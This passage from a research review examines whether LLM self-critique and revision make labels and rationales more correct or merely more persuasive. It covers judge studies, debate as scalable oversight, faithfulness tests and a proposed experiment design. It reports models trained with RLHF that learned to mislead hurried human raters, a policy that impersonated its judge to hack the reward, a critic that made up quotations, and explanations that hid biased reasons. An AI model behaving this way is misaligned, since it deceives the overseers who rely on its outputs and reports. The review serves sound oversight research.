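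Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, which might have made them easier to sway. But explanations still raised ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before the verdict. Even on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy by themselves, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. An instruction to accept answers conservatively raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by 1 point, so developers would have to test the instruction on their own judge.

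An explanation that points to its evidence can mislead judges more than one that doesn't. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, judges accepted 27.0% of wrong answers with no explanation and 42.5% with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the figure rose to 49.7%. The box showed where the object was but gave no evidence that it was the right one. A rationale that quotes a forum comment could have a similar effect, since the quotation may be accurate even when the label is wrong.

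### Coherence and truth in reasoning chains

Stronger judges do not always become more accepting. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. They report false acceptances as a share of all answers. Converted into acceptance rates, their results for one set of 500 factual questions look like this, with the figures for the answer alone before the arrow and those with the reasoning after it:

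| Judge | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges are easily misled and that strong ones can sometimes use the reasoning to spot errors. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but the conversion to acceptance rates suggests that it mostly became stricter. It rejected most of the wrong answers it had been accepting, along with many of the right ones, and did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being stricter raised its accuracy because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered Claude's accuracy from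 about 81% to 74%.

The opposite happened on school arithmetic, where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it then accepted nearly every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning.

The kind of self-bias that Xu and colleagues measured in translation does not seem to explain these results. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them as an outsider who could see the same reasoning.

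To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four statements into each reasoning chain that had nothing to do with the question. In one version the statements were true, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days, so they disrupted the flow of the reasoning without making it less accurate. In another version they were false, with 365 changed to 100. The table gives the percentage of all answers that each judge accepted when the statements came at the start of the chain:

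| Judge | Original chain | True statements added | False statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Breaking the flow of the reasoning lowered judges' acceptance more than adding falsehoods did. Four false statements lowered GPT-4o's acceptance less than four true ones. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek must have rejected at least 97% of the correct ones when the true statements came first. The true statements lowered most judges' acceptance much less when they came at the end of the chain, where Qwen3-8B still accepted 86.0% of the answers.

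None of these statements had any bearing on whether the answer was right. The experiment made the reasoning worse, while revision usually makes it read better. Still, it suggests that a revision could raise acceptance a lot just by tidying up a clumsy opening. The judges gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning first, and judges that reasoned in writing might have learned to ignore the stray sentences.

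### Proofs that look complete

Grading a mathematical proof requires assessing the reasoning itself. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) took 435 proofs that language models had written for competition problems and had experts score them from 0 to 7. The researchers then tested models as graders, with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme.

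Without the solution or the scheme, OpenAI's o3 gave weak proofs, those the experts scored from 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 points too many. It also gave strong proofs 0.8 points fewer than it did with that material. Part of the problem was therefore that it scored good and bad proofs too similarly. With both the solution and the scheme, its average score was almost identical to the experts'. This fits the third view, that the result depends on what the critic knows.

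The best grader took the median of five such o3 runs. It still gave too much credit to some proofs that had false central claims but followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods. But in the researchers' analysis of its failures, it gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%, so being impressed by how a proof looks can't explain most of its mistakes.

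Ma and colleagues also applied critique and revision to the judge by having graders criticise their own assessment before giving a final score. The average error fell from 1.11 to 1.06 points for o3 and rose from 1.40 to 1.42 for the smaller o4-mini. The improvement for o3 is too small to justify the extra calls.

### People with little time

The best-known evidence that people make similar mistakes is two years old and comes from even older models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. One small model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs to solve coding problems from the APPS dataset.

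Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For QuALITY, the reward came from a model that predicted human judgments. For APPS, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because human raters tended to write a few simple tests. People then rated outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to rate each answer with the passage available, or ten minutes to rate each program, which they could run.

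The models barely improved at either task with training, but raters accepted more of their wrong answers afterward. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS.

On APPS, these raters' overall approval rate and error rate each rose by about 14 points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. Nearly all the additional approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs. The raters became worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, not just readier to accept everything. Cai and colleagues did not find this decline on average in their model judges.

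The raters' comments and the models' outputs suggest why. Before training, the QuALITY model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, and the evidence it made up was sometimes nonsense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

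This experiment was on training, and no model criticised or rewrote anything. A few rounds of revision apply milder pressure than training, so they would probably mislead people less. But the raters' weakness matters for revision too. If a reviser removes the contradictions and obvious slips that a hurried reader looks for, approval can rise even though no more labels are correct. Pan and colleagues' raters noticed when GPT-3.5's essay revisions got worse, but an essay's faults are on the page, while someone checking a label may have to go back to the source to find the fault.

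### When the judge also hears an opponent

The evidence so far mostly concerns rationales that nobody contradicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also tested rationales that an opponent contradicts. A judge answered questions about science-fiction stories without access to the text, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. The models arguing the case could read and quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. In a debate, two models argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

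Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with an adviser and 88% after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often the judge chose a model's answer, averaged over cases where that answer was right and cases where it was wrong. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. This is probably because an opponent can expose a weak case, so a skilled debater gains more from having the truth on its side. Without an opponent, optimisation improved the advisers' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

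One way the researchers made models more persuasive was critique and refinement. Another model wrote several critiques of an argument, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the arguer used it to rewrite the argument. This worked better than using a first draft, but not as well as writing several drafts and keeping the one the scoring model rated most persuasive. Combining the two methods did not beat picking the best draft, after accounting for the number of model calls. The researchers suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

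This is fairly direct evidence that revision can make a case more persuasive, though inefficiently. Some of the benefit may come from length. In early tests, refinement often made arguments much longer, and the model judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so Khan and colleagues set strict word limits.

Whether the added persuasiveness does harm depends on what else the judge sees. Ordinary critique and revision is more like the lone adviser than the debate, because the judge reads only the revised rationale. The critic's objections go to the writer, who can remove whatever prompted them. Developers could also show the critique to the judge, as researchers have done to help human labellers.

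The debate results also depended on the quotations. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did worst when it saw only the arguments, better when it saw both arguments and quotations, and best when it saw only the quotations. The free-form argument, the part most like a rationale, made it easier to defend a wrong answer.

### How far the debate results extend

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran similar experiments on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with a debate than with an adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, a debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was also as strong as the debaters, a debate made it less accurate on the text-only tasks. Much of the benefit that Khan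 and colleagues found may therefore have come from giving the judge quotations from a story it couldn't read. Judges were still somewhat more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

In one condition, the adviser chose its own answer, as a model does when it writes a rationale for its own label. These advisers were right between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the kind of task. Judges found them equally convincing whether they had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

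People can show the same pattern on subjects they have strong opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after an exchange with a single adviser, which was wrong about half the time.

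The single adviser swayed people more when it was right. Its disagreement led 75% of people whose first answer was wrong to switch to the right one, but it also led 51% of people whose first answer was right to abandon it. If we treat these as repair and break rates, disagreement from such an adviser helps only people who start below about 60% accuracy. People here started at 63%, and their accuracy fell to 59%. Debate clearly beat the adviser among people with mainstream views, by about 15 points, but the 4.7-point difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

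Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument shifted human debate judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### Training a writer against a critic

A debate opponent can also keep a judge reliable while a model learns to win the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right, and its verdicts served as the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

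Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the other version, the same model also learned to play a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The writer's reward was the share of the judge's votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small, but avoiding a collapse in accuracy matters more because a developer without reference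 labels would not know when to stop training.

In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Prompting the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions did not help. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. With an even weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations, and the judge tended to accept them as real.

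## Whether revision makes a rationale truer to the reasons behind the label

A reader can check whether a rationale's claims are true and support the label, but can't tell from the text whether they describe how the model chose that label. This matters to a developer who reads rationales to learn what a model relies on. If a moderation model flags comments because they contain the word "idiot", but its rationales are about who was insulted, the developer won't know from them that the model will also flag harmless jokes containing the word.

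### Why soundness and faithfulness come apart

Suppose a model labels the rose comment a breach only because it contains "idiot". A rationale that gives this reason is faithful but unsound, because the forum's rule bans insults aimed at other members, not particular words. A good critic would object that the word alone doesn't show a breach. If the model can't change its label, it might then argue that the comment insults the members who prune in July. A critique that asks for stronger reasons can therefore produce a rationale that supports the label better but is less faithful, because it no longer gives the reason the model chose the label.

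A rationale can also be sensible but unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When only the genders were swapped, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. Those are reasonable things to consider when hiring a nurse, so a reader who saw only one version of the question would have little reason to object.

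Even a careful reader can't tell from the text alone whether a rationale gives the model's actual reasons for a label. Two models could write the same rationale for the same label, one because it describes what led to the label and the other because it sounds right, and the reader has to give both the same rating.

In an apparent exception, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) found that plausibility ratings rose with its own measure of faithfulness across six versions of Google's Gemma 2. The comparison was between models, and the larger and instruction-tuned ones tended to do better on both measures, so ratings might help someone choose a model without showing which of its rationales are faithful. GPT-4o supplied the ratings, and one of its six questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o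 could not observe. The researchers urge caution because they had so few models.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds, or look inside the model.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the simplest test in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Take an item that the model has already labelled, and insert an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb.
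2. Ask the model for a label again, and discard the edited item if the label stays the same.
3. If the label changes, have the model explain the new one.
4. Search the explanation for the inserted word, and count the explanation as unfaithful if the word is missing.

If changing "roses" to "old roses" turns the comment from allowed into a breach, the new rationale should mention "old", because that word is the only difference between the two comments and must have contributed to the change. An explanation that leaves out the inserted word is unfaithful, and the unfaithfulness rate is the share of changed labels whose explanations are unfaithful.

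The test detects little beyond one kind of omission. A rationale can pass by mentioning "old" even if it misstates every other influence on the label, or if it never says the word affected the label, as in "the writer insults people who prune old roses". A rationale that refers to "ageing plants" fails because the search looks for the exact word. Yeo and colleagues point out that a model trained to copy the whole input into its explanation would score almost perfectly.

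The test also covers only the items whose labels can change when a single word is inserted. When Wang and Atanasova used it in their experiment on revising explanations, between 2% and 15% of the insertions changed the label, depending on the model and the task. Those items presumably have the least stable labels, and the model's explanations of more stable labels may be better or worse.

### Changing a concept

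Matton and colleagues test the effect of concepts rather than words. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then sample the tested model's answers to each version.

The causal effect of a concept is how far changing it shifts the distribution of answers. If *x* is the original question, *x′* is a version with the concept changed, and *Y* is the model's answer, then

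effect = average over *x′* of *D*(P(*Y* | *x′*) ‖ P(*Y* | *x*)),

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the nursing question, swapping the genders gives

0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The helper model also reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal effects and these rates, taken across the concepts in the question. In the nursing example, the explanations cited traits or skills about 84% of the time, age 67% and gender never. If traits and age each had an effect of 0.1, the correlation would be −0.98, so the explanations would have stressed the concepts that mattered least.

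With few samples and few concepts per question, both sets of numbers are noisy, so Matton and colleagues pool data across questions, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset. In GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found explanations that hid the influence of the models' safety measures on questions designed to reveal social bias. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

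This is a better test than searching for a word, but it ignores the direction of a concept's influence. An explanation that cites a candidate's age as a point in her favour gets full credit even if her age counted against her. The test also can't detect the influence of a concept that the helper model failed to list. Changing one concept at a time can also miss a real influence. If either of two insults in a comment would be enough for a breach, removing one doesn't change the label, so both appear to have no effect. The score describes a model's explanations of a question in general, so a developer can't use it to check whether a particular revision was faithful.

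### Comparing activity inside the model

Activation patching looks at the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Yeo and colleagues run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original question, and the researchers save its activations.
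2. In the corrupted run, they replace a few important words so that a different answer becomes correct, which lowers the probability of the original answer.
3. In the patched run, they use the corrupted question again but restore the saved activations for one token at one layer.

The effect of that token and layer is the probability of the original answer in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The researchers repeat this for each token and layer, from the replaced words onwards, to get a grid of effects. They make a second grid the same way for the model's explanation, averaging over its words. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The instruction-tuned models scored between 0.11 and 0.51 on three tasks.

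A high score means that the model used similar internal states to produce the answer and the explanation, not that the explanation describes those states correctly. "The word 'idiot' decided this" and "the word 'idiot' played no part in this" could plausibly depend on much the same activations, but only one can be true. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model usually lack. Each replacement must have the same number of tokens as the words it replaces.

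The tests don't agree well. On common-sense questions, Yeo and colleagues found that the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2 scored about the same on patching (0.39 and 0.37) and on the word test, which 57% and 59% of their explanations passed. On an older test, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, the smaller model scored 0.89 and the larger 0.15. Improvement on one of these tests is therefore only weak evidence of improvement on the others.

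### Revising explanations while keeping the label

Wang and Atanasova used the word test to check whether models can make their own explanations more faithful. They reasoned that a model should be the best judge of whether its explanation reflects its internal reasoning, because only it can access that reasoning. But when a model writes a critique, it reads the question, the label and the explanation, all of which another model could read too. The fact that it produced the label doesn't guarantee that it can report how it did so.

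The models tested were Falcon3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their three tasks were spotting which of two sentences defies common sense (ComVE), answering multiple-choice common-sense questions (ECQA), and deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither (e-SNLI). For each task, GPT-4o made 20 edited versions of each of 1,000 items. The tested models always gave their most probable output, so random sampling can't explain the changed labels.

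Each model revised its explanation, ideally two short sentences, up to three times. The feedback was either a free-text critique covering whether the explanation reflected the model's actual reasoning and what was missing, or a list of five important input words. The model chose those words itself, or the researchers calculated them from its attention weights (how strongly it draws on each word) or its gradients (how sensitive its output is to each word).

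As a baseline, they used a form of self-consistency adapted to text. The model wrote 20 explanations, and a program kept the one closest in meaning to the average. These are the unfaithfulness rates, in percent, averaged over the four models and three tasks:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text critique | 50.6 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Important words, chosen by the model | 39.0 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
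| Important words, from attention | 38.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Important words, from gradients | 38.8 | 36.8 | 36.3 |

The first explanations were unfaithful 54.8% of the time, and self-consistency, the resampling baseline, lowered this to 49.7%. Free-text critique, the closest method to what developers usually mean by self-critique, did slightly worse than the baseline after one round and about two percentage points better after three. It beat the baseline in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task, but with Falcon3 on e-SNLI it left the explanations slightly less faithful than before. Three rounds of critique and revision also take fewer model calls than the baseline, seven (including the first explanation) instead of 20.

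Feeding back important words worked much better. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and later rounds sometimes undid it. When Falcon3 chose the important words itself on e-SNLI, its unfaithfulness rate fell from 22.4% to 18.9% in the first round but rose back to 22.0% by the third.

Words the models chose themselves helped almost as much as words calculated from their internals. That is encouraging for developers who can't see inside the model they use. It also suggests that free-text critique failed more because the model left useful information out of the critique than because it had none. But the result doesn't show that the models have special insight into themselves, because any competent reader might be able to guess which words matter. Having a different model choose the words would test this.

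### Longer explanations and the search for a word

These results don't reliably show an increase in faithfulness, because the revised explanations were longer. The test checks whether an explanation contains one particular word from the input. Longer explanations usually repeat more of the input, so they contain that word by chance more often.

Suppose a model's explanation repeats a random 45% of the input's words, regardless of what led to the label. The explanation will omit the inserted word about 55% of the time, which is roughly the rate for the first explanations. If a revision repeats a random 64% of the words instead, the rate falls to 36%, matching the best result in the experiment, although the revision is no truer to the reasons behind the label.

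Wang and Atanasova asked the models to keep revisions about as long as the original, but the explanations still grew with each round. Free-text critique produced much longer explanations than the lists of important words did, yet it reduced unfaithfulness less. So extra length could account for all of the seven-point gain from free-text critique, but probably not for the nineteen-point gain from attention.

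The larger gain is also hard to interpret, because the prompt told the model to include the important words in its explanation, and the test then checked whether a particular word was there. If the inserted word was among the five listed words, the model passed by following the instruction. In a smaller trial, listing more words lowered the unfaithfulness rate further, as we would expect if each extra word gave the model another chance to include the right one.

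The feedback can still be useful despite this objection. If the inserted word really changed the label, including it usually makes the explanation more informative, even if the model did so because it was instructed to. It is still unclear whether the rest of the explanation also became more faithful. A fairer experiment would hold length constant and compare the important words with five random words. It would also add a test, such as changing concepts, that word-level feedback is less likely to satisfy automatically.

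Llama 3.1 labelled only 56.9% of the original e-SNLI items correctly, so presumably many of its explanations were for wrong answers. Making those explanations more faithful would still help a developer who wants to know why the model got the answers wrong.

### Faithfulness to an image or a text

Researchers also call a rationale faithful when its statements match a source, such as an image or a document. This report treats that as part of soundness, because a model can describe a photograph accurately and still choose its answer from patterns learned in training, without relying on what the photograph shows.

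In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) studied this second kind of faithfulness in models that reason about images before they answer. They divided each chain of reasoning into perception steps, which describe what is in the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each perception step matched the image.

Their method has an outside detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, look for the first perception step that doesn't match. The tested model rewrites that step, up to three times, and continues its reasoning from there. Because the answer comes last, a corrected step can change it. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three tests of perception, in percent:

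| Test | False perception steps | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |

Unlike revision under a fixed label, this procedure improved the rationale and the answer together. The detector seems to have mattered a great deal, though. On MMVP, the researchers also tried other detectors:

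| Detector | False perception steps (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

When the model had to find its own false steps, it removed few of them and its accuracy fell slightly. This fits the view that revision depends on what the critic knows. Qwen's result is harder to explain, because accuracy fell by three points even though Qwen removed almost as many false steps as Claude did. MMVP has only 300 questions, so the changes in accuracy amount to 5 to 14 answers, and some may be due to chance. With Claude as the detector, accuracy also fell by three points for OpenVLThinker, one of three other models, even though its false steps dropped from 11.8% to 2.3%.

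The fall in false steps may be somewhat overstated too. The detector and the final judge were closely related models that agreed on nearly every step, so a rewrite that passed one would usually pass the other. The judge's counts of false steps correlated with those of human annotators at 0.69, which is reasonable but leaves room for mistakes that both models share. The method also left about 40% of the flagged steps false after three attempts, probably because the model couldn't see what it was supposed to describe.

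### When a rationale matches the image but not the decision

One kind of faithfulness can increase while the other decreases. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to predict whether people would find an image persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Larger models wrote the training rationales after seeing the correct label.

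The researchers then measured three properties of the small models' rationales. Groundedness is whether the rationale matches the image, and consistency is whether the predicted label follows from the rationale. Sensitivity is whether the model gives its original label a lower probability after the evidence cited in the rationale is weakened. To test this, GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction to weaken that evidence, and an image editor carried out the instruction. Of the three properties, sensitivity is the closest to faithfulness in the sense of stating the model's real reasons.

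Training on the rationales raised average groundedness from 61.5% to 79.3% and consistency by about 9 points. But average sensitivity was highest in the untrained models, and it fell noticeably in LLaVA, one of the four models. The researchers suggest that the training rationales named many visual details, some of them unimportant, so the models learned to cite details that had little influence on their decisions. If so, a rationale can become more accurate about the picture but a poorer guide to the decision. The sensitivity test has limits, since human annotators judged that only about three-quarters of the edits worked as intended.

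Lee and colleagues also tried revising the training rationales. They picked out those that failed on groundedness or consistency, and GPT-5 rewrote the poor ones from a judge's feedback while keeping the label. People then checked the results. With the researchers' preferred mix of rationales, accuracy averaged over the two labels changed as follows, in percent:

| Trained model | Original rationales | Revised rationales |
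|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68.6 | 67.0 |

Whether revision helped or hurt also depended on the mix of rationales. With four narrower sets, revision helped Phi and LLaVA every time and usually hurt Qwen. GPT-5 did the rewriting, so this isn't evidence about self-critique. After the revision, the researchers measured only label accuracy, not sensitivity.

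One of their examples shows how a more accurate rationale can give less support to its label. The message was "Clean your home's windows", and the image, which people had found unpersuasive, showed someone in despair in a cluttered room. The original rationale was that the mess drew attention away from the windows. The revision added that large, filthy windows dominated the room and that cleaning supplies lay everywhere. This describes the image better, but it also gives a model learning from it some reasons to label the image persuasive. The researchers suggest that such changes may have made the unpersuasive examples less decisive.

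### Explanations after the answer is revealed

A model's account of its own mistake can also be faithful or unfaithful. In Lee's experiment with handwritten exam answers, DeepSeek V4 often mentioned stereotypes when explaining its mistakes after it learned the truth. Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model decided.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the basic version of the task, DeepSeek assigned the 17-year-old's formal answer to one of the two adults in 38 of 42 trials, so its admission that it had associated writing styles with ages may well be accurate, even though it did the task badly. But DeepSeek also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, so some of the self-criticism may be habitual politeness. Counting explanations that contain a form of "stereotype" can't distinguish accurate self-criticism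 from politeness.

Changing the exam answers could test whether a rationale gives the real reason for a label. If DeepSeek really relied on formality, rewriting the teenager's answer in a casual style should change its choice. Lee's data already contain something close to the word test. When the prompt said the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. A faithful explanation of the additional mistakes should mention the college or the exam. Lee didn't report how many explanations did, but the raw responses are public, so other researchers could count them.

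## How to measure correctness and persuasiveness separately

Most of the experiments described so far measured only one or two properties of a revised label or rationale, and many left out a comparison that could have explained the gain. One larger experiment could cover them all. Suppose a forum's moderators have ruled on 1,000 comments, and a developer hides the rulings from the model. The model labels each comment as allowed or a breach and writes a rationale. The developer saves these drafts and then produces six versions, or arms:

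| Arm | What happens after the draft |
|---|---|
| No revision | The draft stands. The model also labels every comment afresh, to show how much labels vary by chance. |
| Resampling at equal cost | The model labels the comment afresh until it has written as much text as in the self-critique arm. The most common label wins, with one of its rationales picked at random. |
| Rewording | The model rewrites the rationale to the length of the self-critique version, without a critique, and labels the comment again. |
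| Self-critique | The model criticises the rationale, rewrites it and labels the comment again. |
| Critique by another model | A different model writes the critique. |
| Critique with outside evidence | The critic also sees the moderators' rulings on other, similar comments. |

The three views predict different results. If models find their own errors, self-critique should produce more correct labels than resampling or rewording. If revision mainly persuades, self-critique should be no more accurate than either, but judges should accept more of its wrong labels. If the result depends on what the critic knows, the arm with outside evidence should clearly beat self-critique.

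### What the control arms rule out

A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise to a comparison between two models than the choice of questions does. So having the model label the comments again, without a critique, would correct some labels and break others. If a fresh run corrects 40 labels and breaks 40, a critique that does the same may have added nothing.

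A comparison between critique and resampling should allow both the same number of tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method with a vote among independent answers that used as many tokens. To limit the computation, Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question, calculated the accuracy and token count of votes among smaller groups of them, and interpolated between group sizes. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, tested on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. *Self-Refine* with three rounds of critique was less accurate than the vote in every comparison. With the largest model, the difference was 3.6 points on school arithmetic and 6.3 on competition problems.

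In five of the six combinations of model and test, *Self-Refine* also had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer. Either the model hardly changed its answers or it corrected as many as it spoiled, so the developer should check how often each arm changes an answer. Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, and Mirzaei found that it never retried with the smallest model, because that model approved every answer it gave.

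The rewording arm works like a placebo in a drug trial. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, shows why it should run alongside resampling. Three small code models worked on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had failed the tests. In each condition they had four more attempts. These are the numbers of cases solved, worked out from the published differences:

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
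|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its own failing program | 8 |
| The program and generic advice | 11 |
| The program and the tests it failed | 26 |

The failed tests seem to have helped a lot compared with the second and third rows, but compared with the first they only made up for the harm of showing the model its failing program. The design is still worth copying, though larger models may behave differently, since these had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the advantage of real test results over generic advice reversed in a small separate sample.

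*Form, Not Content?* (2026), another evaluation of code repair, includes placebos that pair a task with an error from a different task. A labelling study could do the equivalent by giving the model a critique of a different comment. If labels improve as much as they do with the right critique, the improvement doesn't come from the critique's content.

A second model's critique might help because it finds different errors, or only because it is longer or more firmly worded. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a translation experiment, separates these explanations by rewriting the same critique in different tones and levels of detail while keeping its score, main complaint and recommendation fixed. Every revision starts from the same first translation.

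In the arm with outside evidence, the main danger is that the evidence reveals the answer, as some of the checklists in REFINEBENCH did. The rulings must therefore concern comments other than the ones being labeled. The rulings might also help without any critique, so the developer should have the model label the comments from scratch, given the same rulings.

### What to record

In every arm, the developer counts repairs and breaks and scores each rationale's soundness. Faithfulness tests should cover both the draft and the revision. The rewording arm controls for the advantage that longer rationales have on the word test.

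Besides calibration error, the developer should report average stated confidence before and after revision, separately for right and wrong labels.

Judges should record whether they accept each label, without knowing which arm it came from. Each judge should see only one version of each comment, because a judge who has read the draft may recognise what the revision fixed. The developer then reports acceptance separately for right and wrong labels.

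### Testing whether repairs outnumber breaks

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. It ignores every label that was right both times or wrong both times. Let *R* be the number of repairs, *B* the number of breaks, and *n* = *R* + *B*. If revision were equally likely to repair or break a label, the number of repairs would follow the same distribution as heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is therefore

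*p* = 2 × Σ C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *k* = max(*R*, *B*) to *n*,

with a maximum of 1. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, 8 repairs and 1 break. Accuracy rises by 35 points, and *p* is 2 × (9 + 1)/512, or about 0.04.

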